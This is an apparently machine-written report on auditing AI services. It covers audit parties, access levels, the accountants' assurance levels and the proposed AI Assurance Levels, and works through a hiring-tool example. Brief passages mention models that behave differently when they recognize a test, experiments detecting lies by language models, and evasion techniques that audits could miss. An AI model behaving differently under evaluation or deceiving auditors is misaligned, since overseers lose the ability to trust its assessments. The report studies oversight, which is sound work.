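# Internal and Third-Party Audits of AI Systems and the Assurance They Provide

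## What an AI audit is and who takes part

An AI audit is a systematic check of an AI service, or of the organization that provides it, against criteria set in advance. An AI service here means an AI system together with the people, rules and infrastructure a provider uses to offer it to users. Audits exist because most people who depend on such a service cannot inspect it and have to decide how far to rely on the provider's claims. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) describes audits as routine in finance, health care and food safety but relatively new in AI.

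The word "audit" came to AI from both accounting and social science, which helps to explain why people use it so loosely. Accountants use it for a professional's examination of a company's records, and social scientists use it for an experiment that measures discrimination, for example by sending employers paired applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Unlike an accountant's audit, such an experiment does not need a client, professional standards or a signed opinion, and its targets usually do not know that it is happening. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, find that algorithmic auditing remains closely tied to the social science tradition.

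Writing on AI audits is also vague about who the auditor is. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviewed 58 documents on AI audits that extend beyond the model to the system around it. Only 44.8% used the term "auditor", and most of those did not indicate the auditor's position or qualifications. Nearly two-thirds described several roles sharing the work, typically without saying who is accountable for the outcome.

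### The parties to a claim

A hypothetical employer receives several thousand job applications a year and rents a hiring tool from a vendor. The tool scores each application from 0 to 100 and recommends whom to interview, and a recruiter makes the final choice. The vendor built the tool on an AI model trained by a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the state of the art. The vendor's software sends each application to that model over the internet. The vendor also wrote the instructions that the model receives and the screen that recruiters see.

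The vendor claims that its tool treats applicants fairly regardless of sex or race. To make this checkable, the contract adopts the four-fifths rule, a common test in hiring. Under this rule, the tool must recommend each group at a rate of at least 80% of the rate for the most recommended group. If it recommends 30% of men, it must recommend at least 24% of women. The employer sees little beyond its own applicants' scores, so it cannot tell whether the claim holds for the tool in general.

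Accountants have a standard description of this situation. ICAEW's *three party relationship*, a guide from the British chartered accountants' institute, names a responsible party, a practitioner and users. The vendor is the responsible party because it answers for the tool and makes the claim. The auditor is the practitioner, and the employer is the user of the auditor's result. Job applicants also have a stake in that result, although few will read it. If the vendor tests its own tool and sends the employer a flattering summary, there is no auditor, and the employer has only a second claim from the vendor.

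A company's role depends on the claim at issue. When the frontier developer states that its model resists attempts to extract private data, the developer is the responsible party and the vendor is one of the users. When the employer promises applicants that a recruiter reads every rejected application, the employer is the responsible party. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, the report of a University of Tokyo study group of academics and practicing auditors, accordingly include organizations that only use AI services among those an auditor may examine. The organization an auditor examines is called the auditee. Standards bodies, public authorities that make rules, and insurers are also involved.

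### Audit, evaluation, verification, assurance and certification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler, et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based assessment by a qualified party, intended to assure others that stated information is accurate or that an organization meets the standards that apply to it. Assessment is the broadest term and includes evaluation, which measures or characterizes some property of a system or organization, and verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true.

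A researcher who feeds the hiring tool a thousand applications, swaps the names and records how the scores change has run an evaluation. Someone who recomputes the vendor's published selection rates from the tool's logs has done a verification. An auditor may do both, and must then compare the results with the four-fifths rule and state a conclusion the employer can act on. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) requires an effective external audit to reach such a conclusion, for instance a pass or a fail. Birhane and colleagues instead count an assessment as an audit when the people conducting it are operationally separate from the engineers and pursue accountability for a specific, named target. Using that test, they found 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and excluded papers that treated fairness in the abstract.

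Assurance is harder to define. According to ICPAU's *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from the Ugandan accountants' institute, the term is commonly used for "any type of work that provides confidence to the recipient". *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from auditing. There, an audit examines a system's outcomes, usually after release and to find faults, while assurance also covers the process behind those outcomes, continues throughout the system's life and aims at improvement. In accountants' standards, assurance is the broader category. By its title, the international standard *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022) covers assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information", so an accountant who checked the hiring tool under it would not call the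 work an audit.

For simplicity, this report follows AI practitioners in calling the activity an "audit", whether it examines outcomes or processes. A good audit produces "assurance", which is justified confidence in a claim, given to someone who did not make the claim and cannot check it. The "level of assurance" is how much confidence the audit justifies.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organization meets a published standard. Ema and colleagues explain that a certification body audits conformity with the standard, and an accreditation body examines the certification bodies. The employer can therefore learn from a certificate only what the standard required and the audit checked. If the vendor's certificate covers its management system, the employer learns something about how the vendor runs its business, but nothing directly about the rate at which the tool recommends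 women.

### Internal, external and third-party

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conventional distinction between first-, second- and third-party audits. In a first-party audit, a company audits its own products. In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty or someone it hires conducts the audit, as when the employer sends a consultant to examine the vendor. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the purpose. One of the paper's examples is the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which Facebook engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar.

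Other authors define the types of auditor differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), on auditing in the European Union, classes all of the developer's contractors, including the big accounting firms, as second-party auditors and reserves "third-party" for organizations with no contract. Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contract "internal", even the independent auditors that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of very large online platforms. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, distinguish internal auditors, external auditors whom the organization hires, and third-party auditors whom it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. The Tokyo group follows accounting usage, in which internal auditors work in the organization's own audit department and external auditors come from an independent body outside it.

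| Scheme | Vendor's own audit department | Audit firm the vendor hires | Journalist with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raji and colleagues (convention) | First-party | Third-party | Not usually called an audit |
| *Addressing the regulatory gap* | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | Internal | External |
| Cen and Alur | Internal | External | Third-party |
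| Ema and colleagues | Internal | External | No category |
| Usage from here on | Internal | Third-party | Third-party, if the work is an audit |

The same hired firm has four different labels in the middle column because writers disagree about whether a contract with the audited company matters more than a place on its organization chart. Birhane and colleagues classify auditors by contract because those under contract tend to test for compliance and to limit the company's liability, while those without one pursue harms to the people they speak for. But their label puts a salaried employee and an outside firm in one class, although the firm has other clients and can end the engagement. It also conflicts with the terms used by the accountants and regulators who will write many of the rules.

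The accountants' sense is therefore the better base. Who pays for the audit is a separate fact, which every audit report should disclose. An internal audit is done by the auditee's own audit function, which is separate from the teams it examines and reports to the board. Engineers' testing of their own product does not qualify. A second-party audit is an audit of a supplier by its customer or on the customer's behalf. A third-party audit is done by a body outside the auditee and its customers, whether or not the auditee pays. Kim and colleagues use "third-party" for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, their definition would include the vendor's own audit department, which the definition used here excludes.

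A paid consultant's audit can be hard to classify. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA. Raji and colleagues cite the conflicted reporting of that audit as evidence that a company can distort a consultant's work when it controls publication. It was still a third-party audit as this report uses the term, because ORCAA was outside both HireVue and its customers. The term describes the auditor's position, not how independent the auditor was in practice. If an employer had hired ORCAA to examine HireVue, the audit would have been second-party. If a consultant had helped design the scoring, their work would not count as an audit, because auditors must be separate from the engineers.

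Sources disagree on whether a journalist's investigation can count as an audit. The news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, an algorithm that American courts use to predict reoffending, and reported bias against defendants of color. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call this an audit. Raji and colleagues credit journalists with exposing serious weaknesses in AI systems but note that such oversight is not conventionally called auditing. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* requires formal access, which journalists rarely have. It seems more sensible to decide this by the work done than by who did it. A journalist who names a claim, states the criterion, publishes the method and reaches a conclusion has carried out a third-party audit, though with limited access. Collecting complaints from rejected applicants, though valuable, does not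 meet these conditions.

### The service and the controls behind it

An auditor can examine the service itself or the provider's internal controls, which are the rules, approvals and checks an organization uses to manage its risks. Ema and colleagues say the parties must agree on the scope beforehand, because the methods differ so much that an audit without an agreed scope will fail to meet someone's expectations. They work through the case of a recruitment AI that judges written applications and recorded interviews, which is close to the running example.

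Auditors of that service examine the trained model, its design documents and its training data, which may include old personnel records. They also examine the database, the operating system, any cloud service underneath, and the hardware, including the cameras that record the interviews. In the interface, they check whether applicants learn that an AI is scoring them. To audit the controls, they read rules, interview staff and inspect records. They check, for example, whether management has set a policy for using AI and trained people in it, whether more than one person checks the labels on the training data, and whether the systems department holds back new versions that miss any accuracy threshold it has set.

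An audit can find that the vendor's controls work even if the service is unsound. Suppose the vendor's rules require a bias test before every release, the staff run it, and a manager signs the form. If the test data contain hardly any older women, the tool may still reject older women unfairly, even though the controls worked as written. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic committed to third-party compliance reviews about once a year and limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review could confirm that the company followed every procedure without checking whether the safeguards work. Treating it as a finding of safety would be an example of what auditors call the expectation gap, the difference between what people think an audit guarantees and what it establishes.

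A clean test result for the service also doesn't show that the controls work. The tool may pass the four-fifths test on Monday, and on Thursday the vendor may rewrite its instructions to the model, or the developer may replace the model. Without a rule that requires a new test after such changes, Monday's result describes an earlier version of the product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. For this reason, Kim and colleagues check both process and outcomes, which they call "complementary but incomplete signals". They do not claim that their framework proves that good process causes good results.

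Within a service, auditors make a related mistake when they test only the model but report on the whole system. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of AI systems for classifying melanoma that measured only model-level quantities such as sensitivity. They also cite a count in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% targeted the full system. In the hiring tool, the fault could lie in the vendor's software that turns a résumé into plain text. If that software scrambles résumés with two columns, the developer's model will score the scrambled text consistently, and no test of the model alone will reveal the problem. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole system by one part an abstraction error. Cen and Alur note that New York City's law on bias audits of hiring tools does not settle whether the audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision process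 around it.

### What the auditor can reach

An auditor's findings depend on access, whatever the scope of the audit. With black-box access, an auditor can only choose inputs and observe outputs. Gray-box access adds some of the system's internals. White-box access covers all of them, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training and which determine its behavior. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to documents, source code, training data and the results of internal tests. An auditor of internal controls relies mostly on this kind of material and may never need the weights.

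The term "gray-box access" covers a wide range. For Casper and colleagues, it might mean seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses it for access to the deployment surface: logs, the instructions given to the model, and records of its actions. Definitions of white-box access also differ, since Brundage and colleagues include the training data and Cen and Alur usually do not. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw, because a label such as "gray-box" gives the reader little information by itself.

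Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component. They regard black-box access as the minimum for a meaningful audit because it yields evidence about the system in use, but concede that it cannot show what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice. Casper and colleagues stress how much it misses, such as rare failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger. These positions are compatible because whether black-box access is enough depends on the specific claim being audited. With black-box access and a suitable set of applications, an auditor can measure whether the hiring tool meets the four-fifths rule on that set. If the tool fails, the auditor cannot tell from the same access whether the cause is the developer's model or the vendor's instructions, because the two cannot be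 studied separately.

Access also varies along the supply chain. The employer sees inputs and scores, so it has roughly black-box access. The vendor can inspect its own software, logs and instructions but not the model's weights, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* treats a firm in that position as the typical gray-box case. Only the developer has white-box access to the model. An auditor hired by the vendor can therefore see only what the vendor sees, unless the developer cooperates. Brundage and colleagues conclude that an audit of a downstream company, such as this vendor, would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the frontier model its product uses.

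## What a level of assurance means

Suppose two auditors both conclude that a hiring tool meets the four-fifths rule. One spent three days asking the vendor's staff how they check for bias, while the other spent three months examining the tool's logs and source code. The employer has much better grounds for relying on the second audit. Auditors state a level of assurance so that readers who never see the evidence can tell such audits apart.

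Two assurance scales are relevant to AI services. Accountants use two levels, limited and reasonable assurance, for many kinds of claims. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. Both scales use the word "limited", but they measure different things.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

The accountants' two levels come from ISAE 3000 (Revised), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued in December 2013. Both are still current. IAASB (2026) made only narrow amendments on the use of outside experts, effective December 15, 2026, and *ISSA 5000 Extracts for Limited Assurance and Reasonable Assurance Engagements* shows the same two levels in the IAASB's newer standard for sustainability reports.

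Both levels depend on engagement risk, which ISAE 3000 defines as the risk that the auditor gives an inappropriate conclusion when the claim is materially misstated. A claim is materially misstated if it is wrong by enough to affect users' decisions. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to an "acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor accepts a higher risk, but must still expect the work to raise users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential". The standard attaches no percentage to either level. Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty because auditors test only samples, internal controls have limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

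Suppose the vendor publishes the rates at which its tool recommends men and women, and the employer wants reasonable assurance about them. The auditor first assesses how the figures could be wrong. The logs might omit some rejected applications, or the vendor might guess applicants' sex from their first names. The auditor then studies the vendor's controls over the figures, confirms that they exist without relying only on what staff say, and designs tests for each risk. The auditor must also check that a control works in practice if they plan to rely on it or if other tests could not provide enough evidence.

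A limited-assurance auditor only has to identify the areas where a material error is likely and focus on them. They can rely more on interviews and on comparisons between figures, examine fewer items, and use quarterly totals instead of monthly ones. They must consider how the vendor prepares the figures but do not have to test its controls. If something looks wrong, the auditor must do more. For example, if the rate for women drops sharply in one quarter and the explanation is unconvincing, they must keep investigating until they can conclude either that a material error is unlikely or that the figures contain one.

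The wording of a favorable conclusion differs too. A reasonable-assurance conclusion states that, in the auditor's opinion, the published rates are correct in all material respects. A limited-assurance conclusion states only that "nothing has come to our attention" that causes the auditor to believe the rates are wrong. An auditor who did very little work could truthfully write the same words, so readers need to know what the auditor did. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to summarize the work, normally in more detail for limited assurance. A limited-assurance report must also state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given. Limited assurance ranges from just above inconsequential to just below reasonable, so two reports with the same label can justify different degrees of confidence.

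Unfavorable conclusions have the same form at both levels. If the auditor finds an error that is material and pervasive, they state that the claim does not fairly present the facts. This makes sense because disproving a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. If complete logs show that the tool recommended 30% of men and 18% of women, the auditor can conclude that it failed the four-fifths rule without examining every control. When an error is material but confined to one part of the claim, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion, which makes an exception for that part. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence may have to decline to give any conclusion.

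Under ISAE 3000, criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, so a claim such as "our tool is fair" needs a definition of fairness at either level. One report can contain conclusions at different levels, for instance reasonable assurance on selection rates and limited assurance on how the vendor chose its training data. A vendor that sees poor early results cannot switch to a less demanding audit just by asking, because the auditor may change the terms only with a reasonable justification. Even then, the auditor must not disregard evidence they already have.

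### Agreed-upon procedures

Accountants also perform agreed-upon procedures engagements, which provide no assurance. The client and the practitioner agree in advance on what the practitioner will do, and the practitioner reports the results without drawing a conclusion. IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) requires these results to be facts that another practitioner could reproduce by following the same steps. The report must state that the practitioner expresses no opinion, makes no representation about whether the procedures were appropriate, and might have found other matters by performing more procedures.

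The table shows how each type of engagement could report on the hiring tool, using the same underlying figures.

| Engagement | Who decides what to check | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable assurance | The auditor | In our opinion, the tool met the four-fifths rule in 2026, in all material respects. |
| Limited assurance | The auditor | Based on the work described, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the tool broke the four-fifths rule in 2026. |
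| Agreed-upon procedures | The client and the practitioner together | We recalculated the rates from the vendor's 2026 log. The tool recommended 30% of men and 25% of women. |

In the last row, the employer has to notice for itself that 25% is more than four-fifths of 30%, and decide whether the vendor's log is complete and whether one year of data is enough. An assurance auditor would have had to consider those questions and do more work if the answers were doubtful. IAASB bars a practitioner from accepting procedures they know to be inappropriate for the purpose, such as a set of tests chosen to bias readers. It also cautions against words like "certify" and "verify", which readers could take for an assurance conclusion.

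Many AI evaluations resemble agreed-upon procedures more than assurance. A laboratory runs a fixed set of questions, reports a score and leaves customers to decide what it means for them. Davis and colleagues concluded that the system audits they reviewed were closer to evaluations than to formal audits, partly because most lacked an independent external auditor.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors plan their work with a simple formula:

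audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the same idea as engagement risk. Inherent risk is the chance that a claim would be materially wrong if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct the error. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it, and it is the only one of the three that the auditor directly influences. ISAE 3000 names the three risks but does not multiply them, and it treats assessing them as a matter of judgment rather than precise measurement. The formula that multiplies them is still useful for seeing how weak controls increase the auditor's work.

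Suppose the vendor promises that an applicant's name almost never affects the tool's recommendation. The auditor tests this by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except for the name and counts a failure whenever the recommendations differ. Everyone agrees that a failure rate of 1% or more would break the promise. The auditor wants the audit risk to be at most 5% and judges from experience with similar tools that the inherent risk is 80%.

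The vendor runs its own name test before each release. The auditor examines this control and judges that it would miss a broken tool half the time, so control risk is 0.5. The chance that the tool is broken and the vendor's test has missed it is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. To reduce audit risk to 0.05, the auditor needs a detection risk of 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125. If the auditor instead finds that the vendor often skipped its test, the auditor can't rely on the control, and control risk is 1. Detection risk must then be 0.05 ÷ 0.8 = 0.0625.

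These figures determine how many pairs the auditor must test. A tool that fails 1% of the time passes any one trial with probability 0.99 and all of n independent trials with probability 0.99ⁿ. The auditor needs the smallest n that brings this probability down to the allowed detection risk or below. The last column repeats the calculation for a stricter promise, under which even a 0.1% failure rate would be too high.

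| Vendor's control | Control risk | Allowed detection risk | Trials without a failure, to catch a 1% failure rate | Trials without a failure, to catch a 0.1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches half of broken tools | 0.5 | 0.125 | 207 | 2,079 |
| Earns no reliance | 1 | 0.0625 | 276 | 2,772 |

All the trials must pass. After even one failure, the auditor would need further testing before giving the planned conclusion, although one failure would not prove that the true failure rate is 1% or more.

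Good controls save the auditor only 69 trials in this example. That saving can matter when an auditor checks invoices by hand, but 69 more queries to an AI service may cost almost nothing. The better reason to examine an AI provider's controls is that they can cover things queries cannot show, such as whether anyone will test next month's version.

The 5% figure is the chance, judged before the audit, that the tool is broken and both the vendor and the auditor miss it. An employer holding a favorable report wants a different figure, the share of tools with favorable reports that are broken. Suppose there are 100 tools like this one, vendors fix whatever their controls catch, and sound tools always pass the audit. If control risk is 0.5, 40 broken tools and 60 sound ones reach the auditor. The auditor misses 5 of the 40, so 5 of the 65 favorable reports, or about 8%, are wrong. If the controls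 catch nothing, 80 broken tools and 20 sound ones reach the auditor. The auditor again misses 5, but there are only 25 favorable reports, so 20% of them are wrong. To bring the share of wrong reports down to 5%, the auditor would need about 253 trials in the first case and 431 in the second.

### When the calculation fails

The trial counts are correct only if the trials are independent. Suppose the auditor's 207 pairs come from just 23 résumés, each submitted with nine different pairs of names, and the tool treats all nine pairs for a given résumé alike. The auditor has effectively run only 23 trials. A tool that fails on 1% of résumés would pass all of them about 79% of the time, and the audit risk would be about 32% instead of 5%. Auditors of AI systems can easily make this mistake because software can turn a few examples into thousands of near-copies.

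The trials must also represent the conditions in which people will use the service. If the vendor's software scrambles résumés with two columns and the auditor's sample contains none, no number of trials will reveal the fault. The problem is worse when users try to cause a failure. If each attempt to extract private data from a model has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A skilled attacker will also look for the attempts most likely to work, which a random sample may not include. Some models behave differently when they recognize a test, so the results may not apply to ordinary use.

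An auditor must recognize a failure when it happens. This is simple when the test is whether two recommendations match, but much harder when the claim is that a model does not deceive its users. An auditor who notices only half of the failures would need 415 trials instead of 207 to reach the same detection risk. This calculation assumes that the auditor misses failures at random. If the auditor's method always misses one kind of deception, more trials with that method will not detect it.

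Finally, the formula requires the auditor's tests to be as likely to catch errors that the company's controls miss as any other errors. AI providers and their auditors often use the same public tests, which makes this doubtful. Suppose the vendor and the auditor take their names from the same list, and the tool is biased only against names that are not on it. Whenever the vendor misses the problem, the auditor will miss it too. Detection risk is then 1 for the errors the vendor misses, and audit risk is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4, eight times the target. Grading by AI models can create the same problem. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites Guneet Kohli's "Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes" on correlated errors in panels of AI judges.

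The model is still useful because an auditor who writes down the three risks has to explain why each figure is plausible, and a reader can then see which assumption matters most. But the resulting 5% is only as reliable as those assumptions, and for many claims about AI systems, nobody has the historical data to check them.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their levels for audits of entire frontier AI companies, covering unreleased models, security and internal decision-making as well as public products. Each level indicates how confident the auditor is in the audit's conclusions, and includes all the access provided at lower levels.

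| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | Readiness as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system, with safety filters on or off; the model's written reasoning and its scores for possible next words; written statements from the company, an organization chart and a few internal documents | Private tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attempts to defeat safeguards; interviews with key staff | Achievable, after early pilots |
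| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months, at least | Gray-box access to key systems, with the option to remove all safeguards; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, incidents and decisions; staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests; extensive attacks on safeguards; checking that the tested model is the one in use; comparing policy with practice | Early to mid-2026, with investment in protecting trade secrets and standardizing methods |
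| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data and detailed logs; any system, process or decision; all relevant staff and internal messages about safety | Continuous automated monitoring; research on the models' internal workings; review of major decisions as they happen | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 with significant investment soon |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering, across all infrastructure; full access for several independently selected audit teams; facilities at short notice | Cryptographic checks on hardware; destructive tests of sample chips; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 with significant investment soon |

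At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, basic failures in safeguards, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and cannot rule out capabilities that only a more skilled tester would uncover, systems the company did not mention, or staff practices that differ from the documents. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields would not count this work as an audit, but consider it better than a company's self-assessment.

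AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect sloppy safety work, selective reporting of favorable test results, and policies that staff ignore. For instance, they could report that they reproduced the company's tests of a model and that the company followed its own approval process before releasing it. They cannot rule out problems in the parts they did not sample, and they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

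At AAL-3, everything the company does may be within scope. Auditors should be able to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs, by accounting for the company's use of computing power. They could still miss sophisticated deception that involves tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion among several parties, or compromised hardware. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. Even so, Brundage and colleagues expect that a very skeptical party would not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

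AAL-4 is for that skeptical party. Its name has no established meaning in auditing, and the idea comes partly from arms control verification. It could be used to check an AI safety agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could. Auditors at this level aim to detect even relatively small hidden training runs. The remaining gaps would be evasion techniques that the designers of the verification system had not anticipated and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography.

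Brundage and colleagues estimate the cost of an AAL-1 audit at $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 at $1 million or more, and the top two levels at several million dollars a year, though they describe these estimates as very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

### Access and deception

These levels depend heavily on the auditor's access. For example, a developer might state that it has trained no model more capable than the one it sells. At AAL-1, the auditor largely has to accept the statement. At AAL-2, they can examine samples of the developer's computing records, though a dishonest developer might keep the hidden run out of the sample. At AAL-3, they can compare the developer's total computing capacity with all the work it reports and look for a gap. At AAL-4, they can also check whether someone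 has altered the chips or the logs. More testing of the public model would not help at any level, because the evidence is in the developer's computing records and hardware.

On the accountants' scale, limited and reasonable assurance differ mainly in how much work the auditor does and how much risk of error remains. ISAE 3000 requires auditors to ask about intentional misstatements and to question the evidence, but the higher level does not assume a more dishonest company. A limited-assurance auditor could have access to all of the vendor's logs and still examine fewer of them than a reasonable-assurance auditor would. An auditor with only black-box access might be able to give reasonable assurance on a narrow claim, such as the tool's failure rate on a fixed set of paired applications.

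Accountants attach a level of assurance to a conclusion about a particular claim, while the AALs describe an examination that becomes deeper and broader until it covers the whole company. "Limited assurance" in an accountant's report therefore does not mean AAL-1, and there is no good reason to equate reasonable assurance with AAL-2 or AAL-3. Nor does AAL-1 mean that the auditor followed ISAE 3000. A reader who sees the word "limited" needs to know which scale the auditor used.

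Recent experiments support linking assurance to access for some claims but not others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks as auditors, varying how much of the audited model they could see, how many queries they could make, and how large they were.

Goyal and colleagues tested manipulation by having a dishonest developer answer a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to be hard to detect. The auditor had to distinguish these answers from honest ones across many small models. Results were scored on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. An auditor who saw only the models' final answers stayed at about 0.5, even with 1,400 queries per model. The average score rose by 0.08 when the auditor also saw the raw number behind each answer, by another 0.06 with access to the last internal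 layer, and by another 0.05 with access to the first. The middle layer added almost nothing. The higher AALs address a similar situation, in which the auditee controls the evidence and may be falsifying it.

Measuring fairness gave nearly the opposite result. The auditor used between 4 and 100 queries to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. With a large enough auditing network, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues explain that the model's outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The vendor's four-fifths claim also compares a model's outputs for different groups, so an employer worried about selection rates should ask for more test applications before asking for the model's weights, unless it suspects that the vendor is tampering with the results.

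A third experiment, on lies told by four large language models, shows that access does not guarantee detection. Seeing one internal layer improved the average score by 0.13, but each further layer added 0.01 or less. With full access and the most data, the auditing networks averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on and only 0.67 on other kinds. For one of these, more access made the results worse. According to Goyal and colleagues, this is probably because internal data let the networks learn details specific to the training lies. An auditor with AAL-3 access could make the same mistake and report high confidence after checking only for familiar forms of deception.

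These are laboratory results, and the models in the first two experiments had only five inputs each. Better methods might also let auditors learn more from the same access. But the experiments undermine the idea that more access always produces more assurance. It seems better to treat access as a requirement for certain conclusions, particularly those about concealment, and then ask whether the auditor's methods could use it.

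### Weaknesses and later reception

A high level of assurance can accompany a bad finding, as when an AAL-3 auditor concludes with great confidence that a developer's safeguards do not work. A company that advertises "an AAL-3 audit" without giving the conclusion therefore tells its customers nothing about its safety. Brundage and colleagues accept this, but mostly use favorable examples because they expect companies to fix problems before the results appear. Fixing problems first is good for safety, but it means that customers will see more favorable reports than auditors' first findings would justify.

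The AALs also have no calibrated probabilities. Nobody can say that AAL-2 conclusions are right 90% of the time, or that moving up a level halves the chance of error. Estimating such figures would take many past audits whose conclusions later proved right or wrong, and AI auditing is too new to have them. The levels are a ranking based on expert judgment, which is useful for describing an audit, but an employer cannot use "AAL-2" as a probability in the audit risk formula.

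When the proposal appeared, its most obvious weakness was that half of its levels were impractical. Brundage and colleagues described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible at that time. They forecast AAL-2 for early to mid-2026, which has now passed. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, found that outside evaluations had still mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. Such testing is much closer to AAL-1, and some reviews of frontier developers are presented as meeting that level.

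Auditors may soon get better access. According to GovAI, chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as employees do. GovAI recommends that this work be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and that it begin with the monitoring, permissions and alignment of the AI agents that developers use internally. Such assessments would resemble AAL-3 in their duration and some of their access. To reach AAL-3, evaluators would also need to be able to examine any other area of concern and have white-box access to all models. Goyal and colleagues warn that relying on a few embedded evaluators may provide less independence than using a larger group of outside auditors with shallower access.

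AVERI, the organization behind the AALs, does not plan to become the main auditor. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reported its launch alongside the proposal. In *The Launch of AVERI*, its founder, Brundage, describes it as a research institute that will run some pilot audits but is "not trying to be the auditors exactly". Adoption therefore depends on whether developers, audit firms and governments choose to use the scale. So far, the scale has most clearly influenced other researchers.

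*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), one of those later papers, reviews the AALs and other audit schemes and finds that none proposes to audit whether the people involved understand their own systems. More access would not close this gap, which matters more as developers hand research to AI. An auditor could confirm that a manager approved every release and that the documents match the deployed model, even if the manager did not understand what they were approving. Every AAL already includes interviews, so auditors could add questions about understanding, but they would first need criteria for how much a manager has to know.

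## How AI services are audited

An audit starts with a claim, such as one about a manager's understanding or a tool's fairness, and the criteria for meeting it. The auditor then reads documents, interviews staff, and tests the provider's controls and the system. Finally, they repeat some of the provider's evaluations and check that the version they examined is the one customers use. Auditors often return to an earlier step, for example when they check the change log after a strange test result.

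| Method | What it can show | Access it needs | Who is better placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing claims and criteria | Whether anyone can test the claim at all | The contract and a description of the service | An outsider, because the provider gains from easy criteria |
| Reading documents | What the provider planned and recorded | Internal documents | An insider, who knows which documents should exist |
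| Interviewing staff | How people work in practice | Staff in several roles | Either: insiders know the work, outsiders have no colleagues to protect |
| Testing controls | Whether staff carried out a check, and whether it worked | Records, and the tools behind them | An insider, who can do it all year |
| Testing the system | How the service behaves on chosen inputs | Black-box access at least | An outsider to design new tests, an insider to trace causes |
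| Reproducing evaluations | Whether the provider's results are accurate | Test data, code and the exact version tested | An outsider, because the provider's credibility is in question |
| Matching versions | Whether the results apply to the service on sale | Deployment records and a customer's account | Both, since each sees a different end |

### Fixing the claim and the criteria

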